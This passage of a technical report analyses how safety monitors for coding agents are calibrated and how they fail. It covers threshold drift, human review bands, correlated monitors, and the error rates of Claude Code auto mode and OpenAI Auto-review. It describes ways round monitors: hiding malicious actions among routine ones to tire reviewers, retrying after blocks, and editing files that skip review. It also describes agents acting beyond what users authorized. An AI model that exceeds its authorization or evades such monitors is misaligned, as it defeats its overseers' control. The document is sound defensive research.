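This model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it calculates. To turn the idea into a check, Shire and Kim measured the mean and spread on the stored calibration prompts and tested the result on other prompts. The check assumes bell-shaped scores. For an old threshold T, it estimates:

- change in false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

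The check raises an alert if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the safe scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an update changes these to 0.5 and 1.2. With the threshold T at 2.33, the estimated false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, a 6.4-fold increase, so the check raises an alert. Shire and Kim call the check label-free because it needs no new labels, only stored prompts that people have already judged harmless.

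They compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update, data set and layer from the first phase:

| Check | Failed thresholds caught | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored safe prompts flagged | 94% | 89% |
| General statistical test for changed scores | 97% | 54% |
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 2% | 100% |

Counting is simpler than estimating and worked about as well, but estimating has an advantage when the stored set is small because it uses every score instead of only the few near the threshold. With 200 stored prompts, estimating distinguished failed thresholds from sound ones better than counting.

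About two-thirds of the thresholds in this comparison had failed. If only one update in ten caused a threshold to fail, about half of the estimate's alerts would be false. That is tolerable, because the operator only has to take a closer look after a false alert.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the operator can score the stored safe examples with the updated model and choose a new threshold using the quantile rules described earlier. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts. In all nine first-phase cells, the average false-alarm rate on other prompts returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, close to the 1% target.

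Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a variant for systems that use several thresholds at once. At each release, the developer uses safe examples to convert raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.5 means 0.1%. Other software can then keep its thresholds. Berlin tested the conversion on one card-fraud detector, but not across successive releases. The false-alarm rate stayed within 2.3% of its target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

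Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but may not restore the detection rate. With the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the detection rate was 40% originally, 79% at the outdated threshold and 35% after the reset. On the second data set, it was 71% originally and 63% after the reset. In the other seven cases, the detection rate after the reset was close to or above the original. When safe and unsafe scores overlap heavily, the detection rate is low even before the update, so a reset can't restore much.

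The stored examples used for the reset must also resemble the work the monitor sees. Karne found that thresholds set to flag 1% of one collection of chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. Even slight contamination of the stored examples can ruin the reset, so the operator should restrict who can change them.

### Replacing the monitor's own model

An operator may also replace the model that produces the scores. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared six models for a conversational assistant that listens to a conversation and decides when to offer a hint. A false alarm here is an unneeded hint. Each model gives a score between 0 and 1, but similar scores mean very different things:

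| Model | Threshold for 1% false alarms | For 2% | For 10% | Needed hints detected at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.370 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.360 | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.100 | 66% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.060 | 55% |

Talukder and Haque studied assistants that offer hints, not safety monitors, but a score between 0 and 1 has no fixed meaning in either setting. If an operator switched from Gemma-3-270M to SmolLM2-360M and kept the threshold of 0.205, the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to more than 10%. Switching the other way and keeping a threshold of 0.725 would push false alarms below 1% but also suppress many needed hints. In the study's worst case, a model running at another model's threshold lost 28 percentage points of F1.

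Updating a model can shift its scores or, worse, make nearly all of them identical. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three language models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, and the new Gemma model may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, even though its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

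No threshold can separate proposals with identical scores. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores, and the problem didn't appear when the model scored code reviews, so an operator has to test the new version on the monitor's actual task. The proposals' ranking also changed. Even with Qwen, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were different after the update, though some of that may be random variation between runs.

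Zhang and Yang suggest testing the new model on about 200 scores before switching to it. If the scores now cluster on a few values, the operator should not switch. If the order of the scores has changed by more than it does between repeated runs of one version, the operator should score the items again with the new model, because no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order. If only the overall level has moved, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs for these decisions after seeing much of their data, then got the diagnosis they expected on two later pairs of models.

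### What to measure after each update

An operator needs stored examples of both safe and unsafe actions, with everything the monitor would have read when judging them. Stored scores alone are no use, because the updated model has to score the examples afresh. While the old version is still running, the operator can test the new one as follows:

1. Score all the examples with both versions, using the exact prompt format planned for live use.
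2. Check that the new scores still vary, and that the share of safe actions at the maximum score is below the false-alarm budget.
3. Count the safe actions flagged at the current threshold.
4. Count the unsafe actions flagged at that threshold, separately for each kind, and compare AUROC between versions.
5. If the ranking has held but the false-alarm rate has moved, reset the threshold on some of the safe examples and repeat the counts on examples not used for the reset.

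If AUROC has dropped, a new threshold can't recover the lost separation, and the operator has to repair or retrain the monitor. The separate counts in step 4 matter because overall figures can hide a failure on one category of harm. In one experiment, Shire and Kim produced updates that cut detection of a single category while both AUROC and the label-free check looked normal. Testing on small sets of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed the loss each time, although they designed this test after seeing the earlier results.

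The number of safe examples determines how small a change the operator can see. Berlin gives a rule for measuring a false-alarm rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence:

- number of safe examples ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Measuring a 1% false positive rate to within half its value takes 1,600 safe examples, and measuring it to within a tenth takes 40,000. Detecting a large increase takes far fewer. With 1,000 safe examples, a rise from 1% to 15% means about 150 are flagged instead of about 10.

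If a provider can change a hosted model without notice, the operator can't run this test in advance. Scoring a fixed sample every day would at least reveal the change soon after it happens.

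## What can be done when no single threshold is acceptable?

When every threshold blocks too much work or lets too much harm through, the operator can send doubtful actions to a person, combine several weak scores, or give the monitor better information or training. Some actions may not need a score, because a fixed rule covers them or someone can undo them.

### Sending doubtful actions to a person

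With two thresholds, the system allows actions that score below the lower one, blocks those that reach the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, gives the best positions for both. Let c be the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. As with a single threshold, allowing an action with probability p of being unsafe costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FA. Review is the cheapest choice when c is below both:

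- c / C_miss < p < 1 − c / C_FA

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version in which each error costs 1, so that the band runs from c to 1 − c. For unequal costs, *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) adds the condition for a band to exist at all:

- c < (C_miss × C_FA) / (C_miss + C_FA)

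If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, this means roughly that a review must cause a smaller loss than wrongly blocking a safe action.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer clears every safe action but catches only a share q of the unsafe ones. The expected cost of a review rises to c + p(1 − q) × C_miss, and the band shrinks at both ends:

- c / (q × C_miss) < p < (C_FA − c) / (C_FA + (1 − q) × C_miss)

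The table applies this to the earlier example, in which one action in 1,000 is unsafe and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. A review is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. The cost columns give the expected total per 1,000 actions, measured in units of one false alarm.

| Unsafe actions the reviewer catches | Review if the chance of being unsafe is | Safe actions reviewed, d′ = 3 | Cost, d′ = 3 | Safe actions reviewed, d′ = 0.5 | Cost, d′ = 0.5 |
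|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% to 90% | 23% | 35 | practically all | 100 |
| 90% | 0.011% to 0.89% | 21% | 67 | practically all | 200 |
| 50% | 0.02% to 0.18% | 12% | 116 | 92% | 580 |
| No reviewer | – | none | 134 | none | 802 |

With d′ = 0.5, review greatly reduces the expected loss, but only because a person checks nearly every action, and the monitor contributes almost nothing. The upper threshold is also very sensitive to the reviewer's mistakes. With a perfect reviewer, the system should block an action outright only if it is at least 90% likely to be unsafe. If the reviewer misses one unsafe action in ten, that figure drops below 1%, because each miss does so much harm.

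*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. An operator can instead pick two points on the ROC curve that minimize total cost on labelled data. One version also caps the share of cases sent to review, which suits an operator with few reviewers.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for agents that audit medical records. They choose the policy that sends the fewest cases to human review while meeting a reliability target, then test it unchanged on held-out cases. Two of their agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own, but to reach 76% reliability with human help, the first needed review on 39.2% of cases and the second on 29.6%. The amount of review needed depends on how well an agent's stated confidence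 identifies its wrong answers, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### When the reviewer gets tired

The share q is unlikely to stay fixed as the number of reviews grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews. After that, each review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation used 125 deliberately difficult actions from coding agents, which a language model scored. The scores overlapped so much that avoiding every miss meant escalating about 100% of the safe actions.

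With a capacity of 50 reviews, escalating everything let 39% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 72% of actions let 22% through. With a capacity of 10, escalating everything let 69% through, while escalating 64%, the best rate, let 56% through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. No human reviewers took part, so the size of the effect for real people is unknown.

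An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions, while one that escalated 26% stopped every attack until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions.

### A monitor that can execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. It learned from about 7,800 labelled actions, many of them by agents working in real office software such as a ticketing system and a password manager. The model assigns a probability to each choice. If "refuse" has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates:

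- execute share = p(execute) / [p(execute) + p(ask)]

It executes the action if this share is at least τ and otherwise asks. Raising τ produces more questions but never changes a refusal.

Chen and colleagues report two error rates. The over-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "execute" that the model asked about, and the under-ask rate is the share labelled "ask" that it executed. They first picked τ = 0.68 by trying every value on the test data. As a check, they repeated the training with some examples held back, chose τ = 0.65 on those examples, and froze it before testing.

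| Threshold | Test data | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68, chosen on test data | Familiar sources | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| 0.65, chosen on held-back data | Familiar sources | 4.63% | 5.12% |
| 0.68, chosen on test data | Unfamiliar email service | 16.49% | 7.69% |
| 0.65, chosen on held-back data | Unfamiliar email service | 13.95% | 9.68% |

The choice of data for setting τ hardly affected the rates, but the change of service did. In the bell-curve model, the rates on familiar sources correspond to a d′ of about 3.3 between "execute" and "ask" actions, and those on the email service to about 2.4. Safety Sentry can keep both rates low mainly because its training separated the two groups. The same three choices would not keep both rates low for a monitor with d′ = 0.5.

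The best-balanced threshold also varied by service, from 0.38 for the ticketing system to 0.78 for the password manager. These figures are rough because the test set had fewer than 100 actions per service on average. Adjusting τ also does little about the most serious cases. The model failed to refuse about 7% of the actions it should have refused, and a higher τ could at best make it ask about some of them.

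### Combining weak monitors

Suppose that several monitors score the same action, and that their scores follow bell curves and err independently. The best combination weights each score by its monitor's d′ and adds them up. The gap between the safe and unsafe means is then the sum of the squared d′ values, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives:

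- combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

Two monitors with d′ = 0.5 each have a combined d′ of 0.71, which lowers the equal error rate only from 40% to 36%. Reaching a combined d′ of 3 takes 36 such monitors.

Monitors built on similar language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this by splitting the random part of each model's result into a shared component and a private one. If ρ is the correlation between any two monitors' scores, averaging n of them shrinks the private part but leaves the shared part alone. For monitors of equal quality:

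- combined d′ = d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

However many monitors the operator adds, the result can't exceed d′ / √ρ. These are the equal error rates for monitors that each have d′ = 0.5:

| Number of monitors | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 37% | 38% |
| 9 | 23% | 29% | 36% |
| 36 | 7% | 24% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 21% | 35% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that judged the same 1,000 items, and calculated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling on how many independent votes a panel of any size can be worth, which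 is about 2.6 at a correlation of 0.39.

Combining different kinds of monitor helps more than combining similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran four language-model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

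An independent layer can still be weak, however. The rules missed 53% of unsafe actions in cloud and database work, which they were not written for. Nobody in the study tried to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew them could write an unsafe action that matched none.

A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it helped in combination with others. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the share of actions that the rules missed fell by a fifth. But any combination of three judges had already caught all the newly detected actions that mattered, so the combined system caught nothing more. Results also depended on whether a verdict of "review" counted as catching an unsafe action. One judge missed 1.4% of unsafe actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. The second figure is the relevant one for an operator with no reviewers.

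Blocking an action when any monitor flags it is simpler than adding scores, but false alarms accumulate. If two independent monitors with d′ = 0.5 each flag 5% of safe actions, together they flag 9.75% and catch 24% of unsafe ones. At the same 9.75% false-alarm rate, one monitor alone would catch 21%, and the sum of their scores would catch 28%. In the authorization tests by Jing and colleagues, a second reviewer with veto power rejected 171 lawful requests.

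### Adding up evidence over a session

The same formula applies to successive actions by one agent. If every action in a harmful session scores on average half a standard deviation higher than a safe action, and the random variations are independent, the total over 36 actions has a d′ of 3. But if only one of the 36 is harmful, the total has a d′ of 0.5 / √36, or 0.08, because the other 35 add only noise. Adding scores is therefore suited to detecting persistent misbehavior, but not a single harmful action such as deleting the wrong folder.

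Sometimes harm comes from a combination of steps that can each look ordinary, such as reading a confidential file, summarizing it and sending the summary to an outside address. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can remember which sensitive data an agent has seen, which permissions it has gathered, how often it has tried something unsafe and how much it has spent. They tested it on 120 scripted sessions, 95 of which became dangerous at a known step. With this memory, the monitor caught all 95 dangerous steps, compared with none without it, and raised no alarms in the 25 legitimate sessions.

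Hossain and colleagues wrote both the sessions and the monitor, so real sessions would be harder. Even if the sessions were realistic, 25 clean ones are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The experiment still shows that a monitor that stores a specific fact can work where a running total of scores would not.

### Giving the monitor more facts

If the monitor lacks the deciding fact, such as an approval record or the output of an earlier tool call, supplying that fact can separate the scores of safe and unsafe actions. The monitor in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which rechecks flagged calls, has no access to tool outputs and so can't check where a value came from. It tends to keep the flag, and it cleared only 23 of 73 harmless calls.

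Adding a fact to the input helps only if the monitor uses it. Chen and colleagues paired some actions with a note about the user, who might have approved a routine task in advance or asked to confirm anything irreversible. For cases where the note changed the right answer, they compared accuracy on the same actions with and without it. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 69.6% to 52.2%. Safety Sentry, which was trained on such notes, fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%.

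Retraining Safety Sentry without the 1,535 examples that contained notes lowered its accuracy on test actions with notes from 87.5% to 74.3%. It stopped to ask about 29% of the actions it should have executed, up from 11%. Accuracy on actions without notes barely changed.

Extra facts can also be wrong. In a test on 100 examples, contradictory or outdated notes reduced Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%. An attacker who can edit the notes could use them to mislead the monitor.

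### Changing the training

Training can improve the separation between safe and unsafe scores and also move the operating point. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that takes an agent's history and next action as input and outputs a decision to continue, ask or stop. For each harmful run in the training data, they marked the step where the risk first became visible, the step that broke the policy, and the last step at which stopping would still have prevented the harm.

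The reward for each choice depended on these marks. Before any risk was visible, continuing earned 1 point and asking or stopping lost 1. Once the risk was visible but the agent had not yet broken the policy, asking earned 1, stopping earned 0.5 and continuing lost 1. At the last preventable step, only stopping earned points.

To make the monitor more permissive, Gu and colleagues retrained it with a reward of 1.25 instead of 1 for correctly letting a run continue. The share of safe runs it left uninterrupted rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, but the share of harmful runs it failed to stop in time also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%. The table compares the two versions with the untrained model and with StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor in the study. It counts interventions at any point in a run, including late ones. The last column converts the two rates with the bell-curve model.

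| Monitor | Safe runs interrupted | Harmful runs detected | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 35.9% | 64.4% | 0.7 |
| StepGuard | 21.5% | 67.7% | 1.2 |
| StepSafe-4B | 20.0% | 73.0% | 1.5 |
| StepSafe-4B, higher reward for continuing | 15.7% | 64.0% | 1.4 |

Training doubled the implied d′, but changing the reward afterwards had much the same effect as moving a threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Changing the reward also required a new training run, whereas changing a threshold takes seconds. It is still useful for a monitor that gives only verdicts, or whose scores all cluster at 0 and 1.

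Gu and colleagues also tested the monitor on 327 pairs of runs, one safe and one harmful, in which the agent had the same task. StepSafe judged both runs correctly in 76% of pairs, compared with 36% for the untrained model, and flagged both in 17%, compared with 55%. During training, the model wrote rules explaining why a recurring false alarm was harmless, and the system kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of those alarms and none of the matching violations. Adding this feedback, along with explanations of real violations, raised the share of correct pairs from 68% to 76%.

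Even so, the trained monitor interrupts one safe run in five, which few users would accept. Operators who rely on a hosted model may be unable to retrain it.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Some checks don't need a score. Ordinary software can check whether an agent has permission to write to a database, whether a payment exceeds a limit, or whether an email is going outside the company. A rule can also exempt harmless actions from scoring. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe actions and false alarms are independent, exempting 15 of a task's 20 safe actions cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to 23%. But the monitor will never catch an unsafe action that fits the exemption.

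NEXUS combines rules with a risk score. It checks an agent's plan against nine rules and searches the details for items such as passwords and sensitive file paths. If it finds two critical violations, it blocks the plan. If it finds only one, the score determines whether it blocks the plan or asks the user. For lesser violations, it asks the user or requests a revised plan. If the plan breaks no rule, NEXUS may still ask the user when the score is high.

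Hossain and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for NEXUS's risk score on their main benchmark. NEXUS caught 94.2% of unsafe plans with every pair. The thresholds affected only the kind of intervention, such as whether NEXUS blocked a plan or asked about it. They attribute the constant rate to rules that fire on every unsafe plan, but in their own results NEXUS allowed six of the 103 unsafe test plans. It also flagged one of 25 safe plans.

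The thresholds probably mattered so little because the test set had few borderline cases. Nearly all of its plans came from nine templates, and most of the unsafe ones broke a rule in an obvious way. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds would matter on data with more medium-risk plans.

They also wrote 200 plans without referring to the rules' vocabulary. NEXUS interrupted 16 of the 35 safe plans. According to the paper's breakdown of decisions, it allowed 23 of the 165 unsafe ones (14%), although a summary table gives 21%.

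The results were worse still on AgentHarm, a public benchmark in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. NEXUS received the list of tools but not the user's request, and rules, like scores, need the fact that distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones. Its reported precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the harmless ones, which is close to guessing.

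### Making mistakes cheaper

An operator can also reduce the harm a miss does. The agent that deleted a user's remote branches would have caused little trouble if the server had kept deleted branches for 30 days. An agent can edit a copy of a file instead of the original, and an email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so someone can cancel them.

In the worked case, raising the monitor's d′ from 0.5 to 3 reduces the expected loss per 1,000 actions from 802 to 134. If the operator instead makes the average miss ten times less harmful, allowing every action without a monitor gives an expected loss of 100. Backups and delays also have costs, but for many actions they will cost less than a sixfold improvement in d′.

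Reversibility also gives a monitor more time to decide. In StepSafe's terms, it moves the last preventable step later, so the monitor can observe what the agent does next first. This helps only if someone notices the damage while it can still be undone.

Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can take back a password once an outsider has read it, and recovering a payment may depend on the recipient's goodwill. If such actions are rare, a fixed rule can send all of them to a person for review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so this rule would require about eight reviews per 1,000 actions, whereas Chow's rule with a weak monitor would require nearly 1,000.

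## At what error rates do deployed approval systems for coding agents run?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for monitors that approve a coding agent's actions in place of the user. On data Anthropic collected, the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of unsafe actions and flagged 0.4% of safe ones. On an outside benchmark of ambiguous requests, it missed 54% to 81% of unsafe actions and flagged 20% to 37% of safe ones.

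### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as an option for users tired of approving every command. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands that the user has approved in advance in narrow terms.
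2. It allows most edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the monitor. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning.
4. If the first stage wants to block the action, a second stage reads the same text and reasons before it decides.
5. If the second stage also wants to block the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another route.

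The second stage does the job of the human reviewer in a review band, but only for actions that the first stage would block. Anthropic measured the error rates with and without it:

| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

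The tool calls came from Anthropic's employees. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic took the 52 examples of such actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. It released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. Raising the first stage's threshold would probably have worked much less well. In the bell-curve model, the first stage has a d′ of 2.9, and a threshold high enough to cut its false alarms to 0.4% would raise its miss rate to 41%. The two stages together have a d′ of about 3.6.

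These conversions are rough because the miss rate is based on only 52 actions. A 17% miss rate means about nine were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, with an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions, so the miss rates may be higher on new ones. The set also can't include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

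In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every rewording did more harm than good.

The March figures also describe an older monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The current default is Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since added many rules.

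### A threshold made of words

Anthropic describes no numerical threshold for the first stage. The last instruction in each stage's prompt serves that purpose instead. In the first stage, it is to "err on the side of blocking", and in the second, it asks for careful reasoning. The two prompts are otherwise identical.

Slightly raising a numerical threshold makes the monitor flag the same actions as before or slightly fewer. The effect of rewording an instruction is harder to predict. A milder phrase might change the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points, and it might release some actions while flagging others that used to pass. The developer has to test each new wording, and 52 unsafe examples are too few to reveal small differences.

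Wording may also change the model's assessment of the risk. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a blog post, describes a study by Kudum and colleagues in which language models reviewed code changes. When the prompt mentioned the consequences of mistakes, the models' stated probabilities of failure changed by up to 9.6 percentage points, although the code and evidence were the same.

A developer with access to the probability behind the first stage's yes or no could set a numerical threshold on it. Claude Code may now do something like this, since *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions "approval thresholds" that Claude Code sets for Sonnet 5. However, the settings Anthropic documents for users are rules written in ordinary prose. Some rules block an action whatever the user says. Others block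 it unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action, so a rule of this kind against force-pushing would allow it if the user said "force-push this branch" but not if they said "clean up the repo".

The monitor's error rates also depend on what it reads. When Anthropic showed it only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest unsafe actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

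### Why a false alarm costs little

After a false alarm, the agent can usually find another way to do the work, so it typically has to retry once. If each false alarm ended the session, auto mode would be of little use for long tasks, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. False alarms alone would seldom trigger the limit of 20 blocks in a session, because 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 reviewed safe actions at the average rate.

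Under the expected-cost rule, less harmful false alarms justify a stricter monitor. If a stopped session wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a retry wastes ten seconds, letting the agent continue after a false alarm cuts the loss by a factor of 60. The operator can then flag actions whose odds of being unsafe are 60 times lower.

Retries also make unsafe actions more likely to get through. If an unsafe action has a 17% chance of getting through and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%. Real attempts are not independent, and the refusal includes an instruction not to work around the block, but the limit on repeated blocks is still a useful safeguard. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached that limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

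### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the agent can reach. Actions allowed inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs access beyond the sandbox, for instance to contact a website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the request goes to a second Codex agent. This reviewer reads a shortened record of the session, including the outputs of earlier tool calls, which Anthropic's monitor doesn't see. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything.

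The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, the working agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Codex interrupts the working agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

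OpenAI's staff generate too few dangerous actions to measure detection, so Trębacz and colleagues used existing and synthetic test sets:

| Test set | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

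The lower figure for prompt injection depends on what counts as unsafe. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly let these extra cases through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. On MonitoringBench, a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching the specific action that does harm.

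### Why an approval rate is not a false-alarm rate

On a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, Auto-review approved 99.1%. It's tempting to read the remaining 0.9% as the false-alarm rate, but some of those denials may have been correct. The two are related by:

- denial rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

The reviewer denied 0.9% of requests, but its false-alarm rate depends on how many requests were unsafe and how many of those it caught. If none were unsafe, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%. If 1% were unsafe and the reviewer caught 90% of them, all the denials were correct, so the false-alarm rate was zero. A reviewer that denied 0.9% of requests at random would have the same approval rate without distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones.

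Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. Every denial would be a false alarm if users were always right, but the researchers warn that users approve commands without fully understanding them.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, contain at least one block. It presents this as evidence that the monitor works without slowing legitimate tasks. But this figure, too, doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

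The published rates also don't show whether Anthropic's monitor or OpenAI's is better. OpenAI's approval rate covers only requests to leave a sandbox, and Claude Code doesn't select actions in the same way. The unsafe examples also differ. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of real overeager actions but 5.7% of synthetic leaks, so OpenAI's 90.3% detection rate on synthetic overeager actions might be much lower on real ones.

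### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might affect and how risky the environment was. For each request, a fixed rule defined which targets the agent was allowed to change.

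The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model labelled them using the rule, and a person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions that reached the monitor | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

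The file edits account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without consulting the monitor. Version control offers little protection if editing a file immediately cancels a colleague's job.

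Even among the actions that reached it, the monitor blocked 30% of unsafe actions and 32% of safe ones, which implies a d′ of about zero, so changing its strictness would not have helped. In high-risk environments, such as a live production system, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues say their result is compatible with Anthropic's because the two tests use different kinds of work. Anthropic collected cases of accidental overreach from ordinary sessions. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their stress test, so that the command to cancel the user's job looks almost the same as the command to cancel someone else's.

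Some of the labels also depend on limits that a monitor can't infer from the requests. Ji and colleagues describe their rule as a mechanical application of each request, but their broadest requests ask for "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", and the labels still count other people's jobs as forbidden.

### What happens when the request states the limits

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent with a similar monitor. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 unsafe actions (54%) and flagged 37% of safe ones. Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and flagged 10%, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and flagged 31%. None flagged unsafe actions significantly more often than safe ones. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each monitor judged only its own agent's actions.

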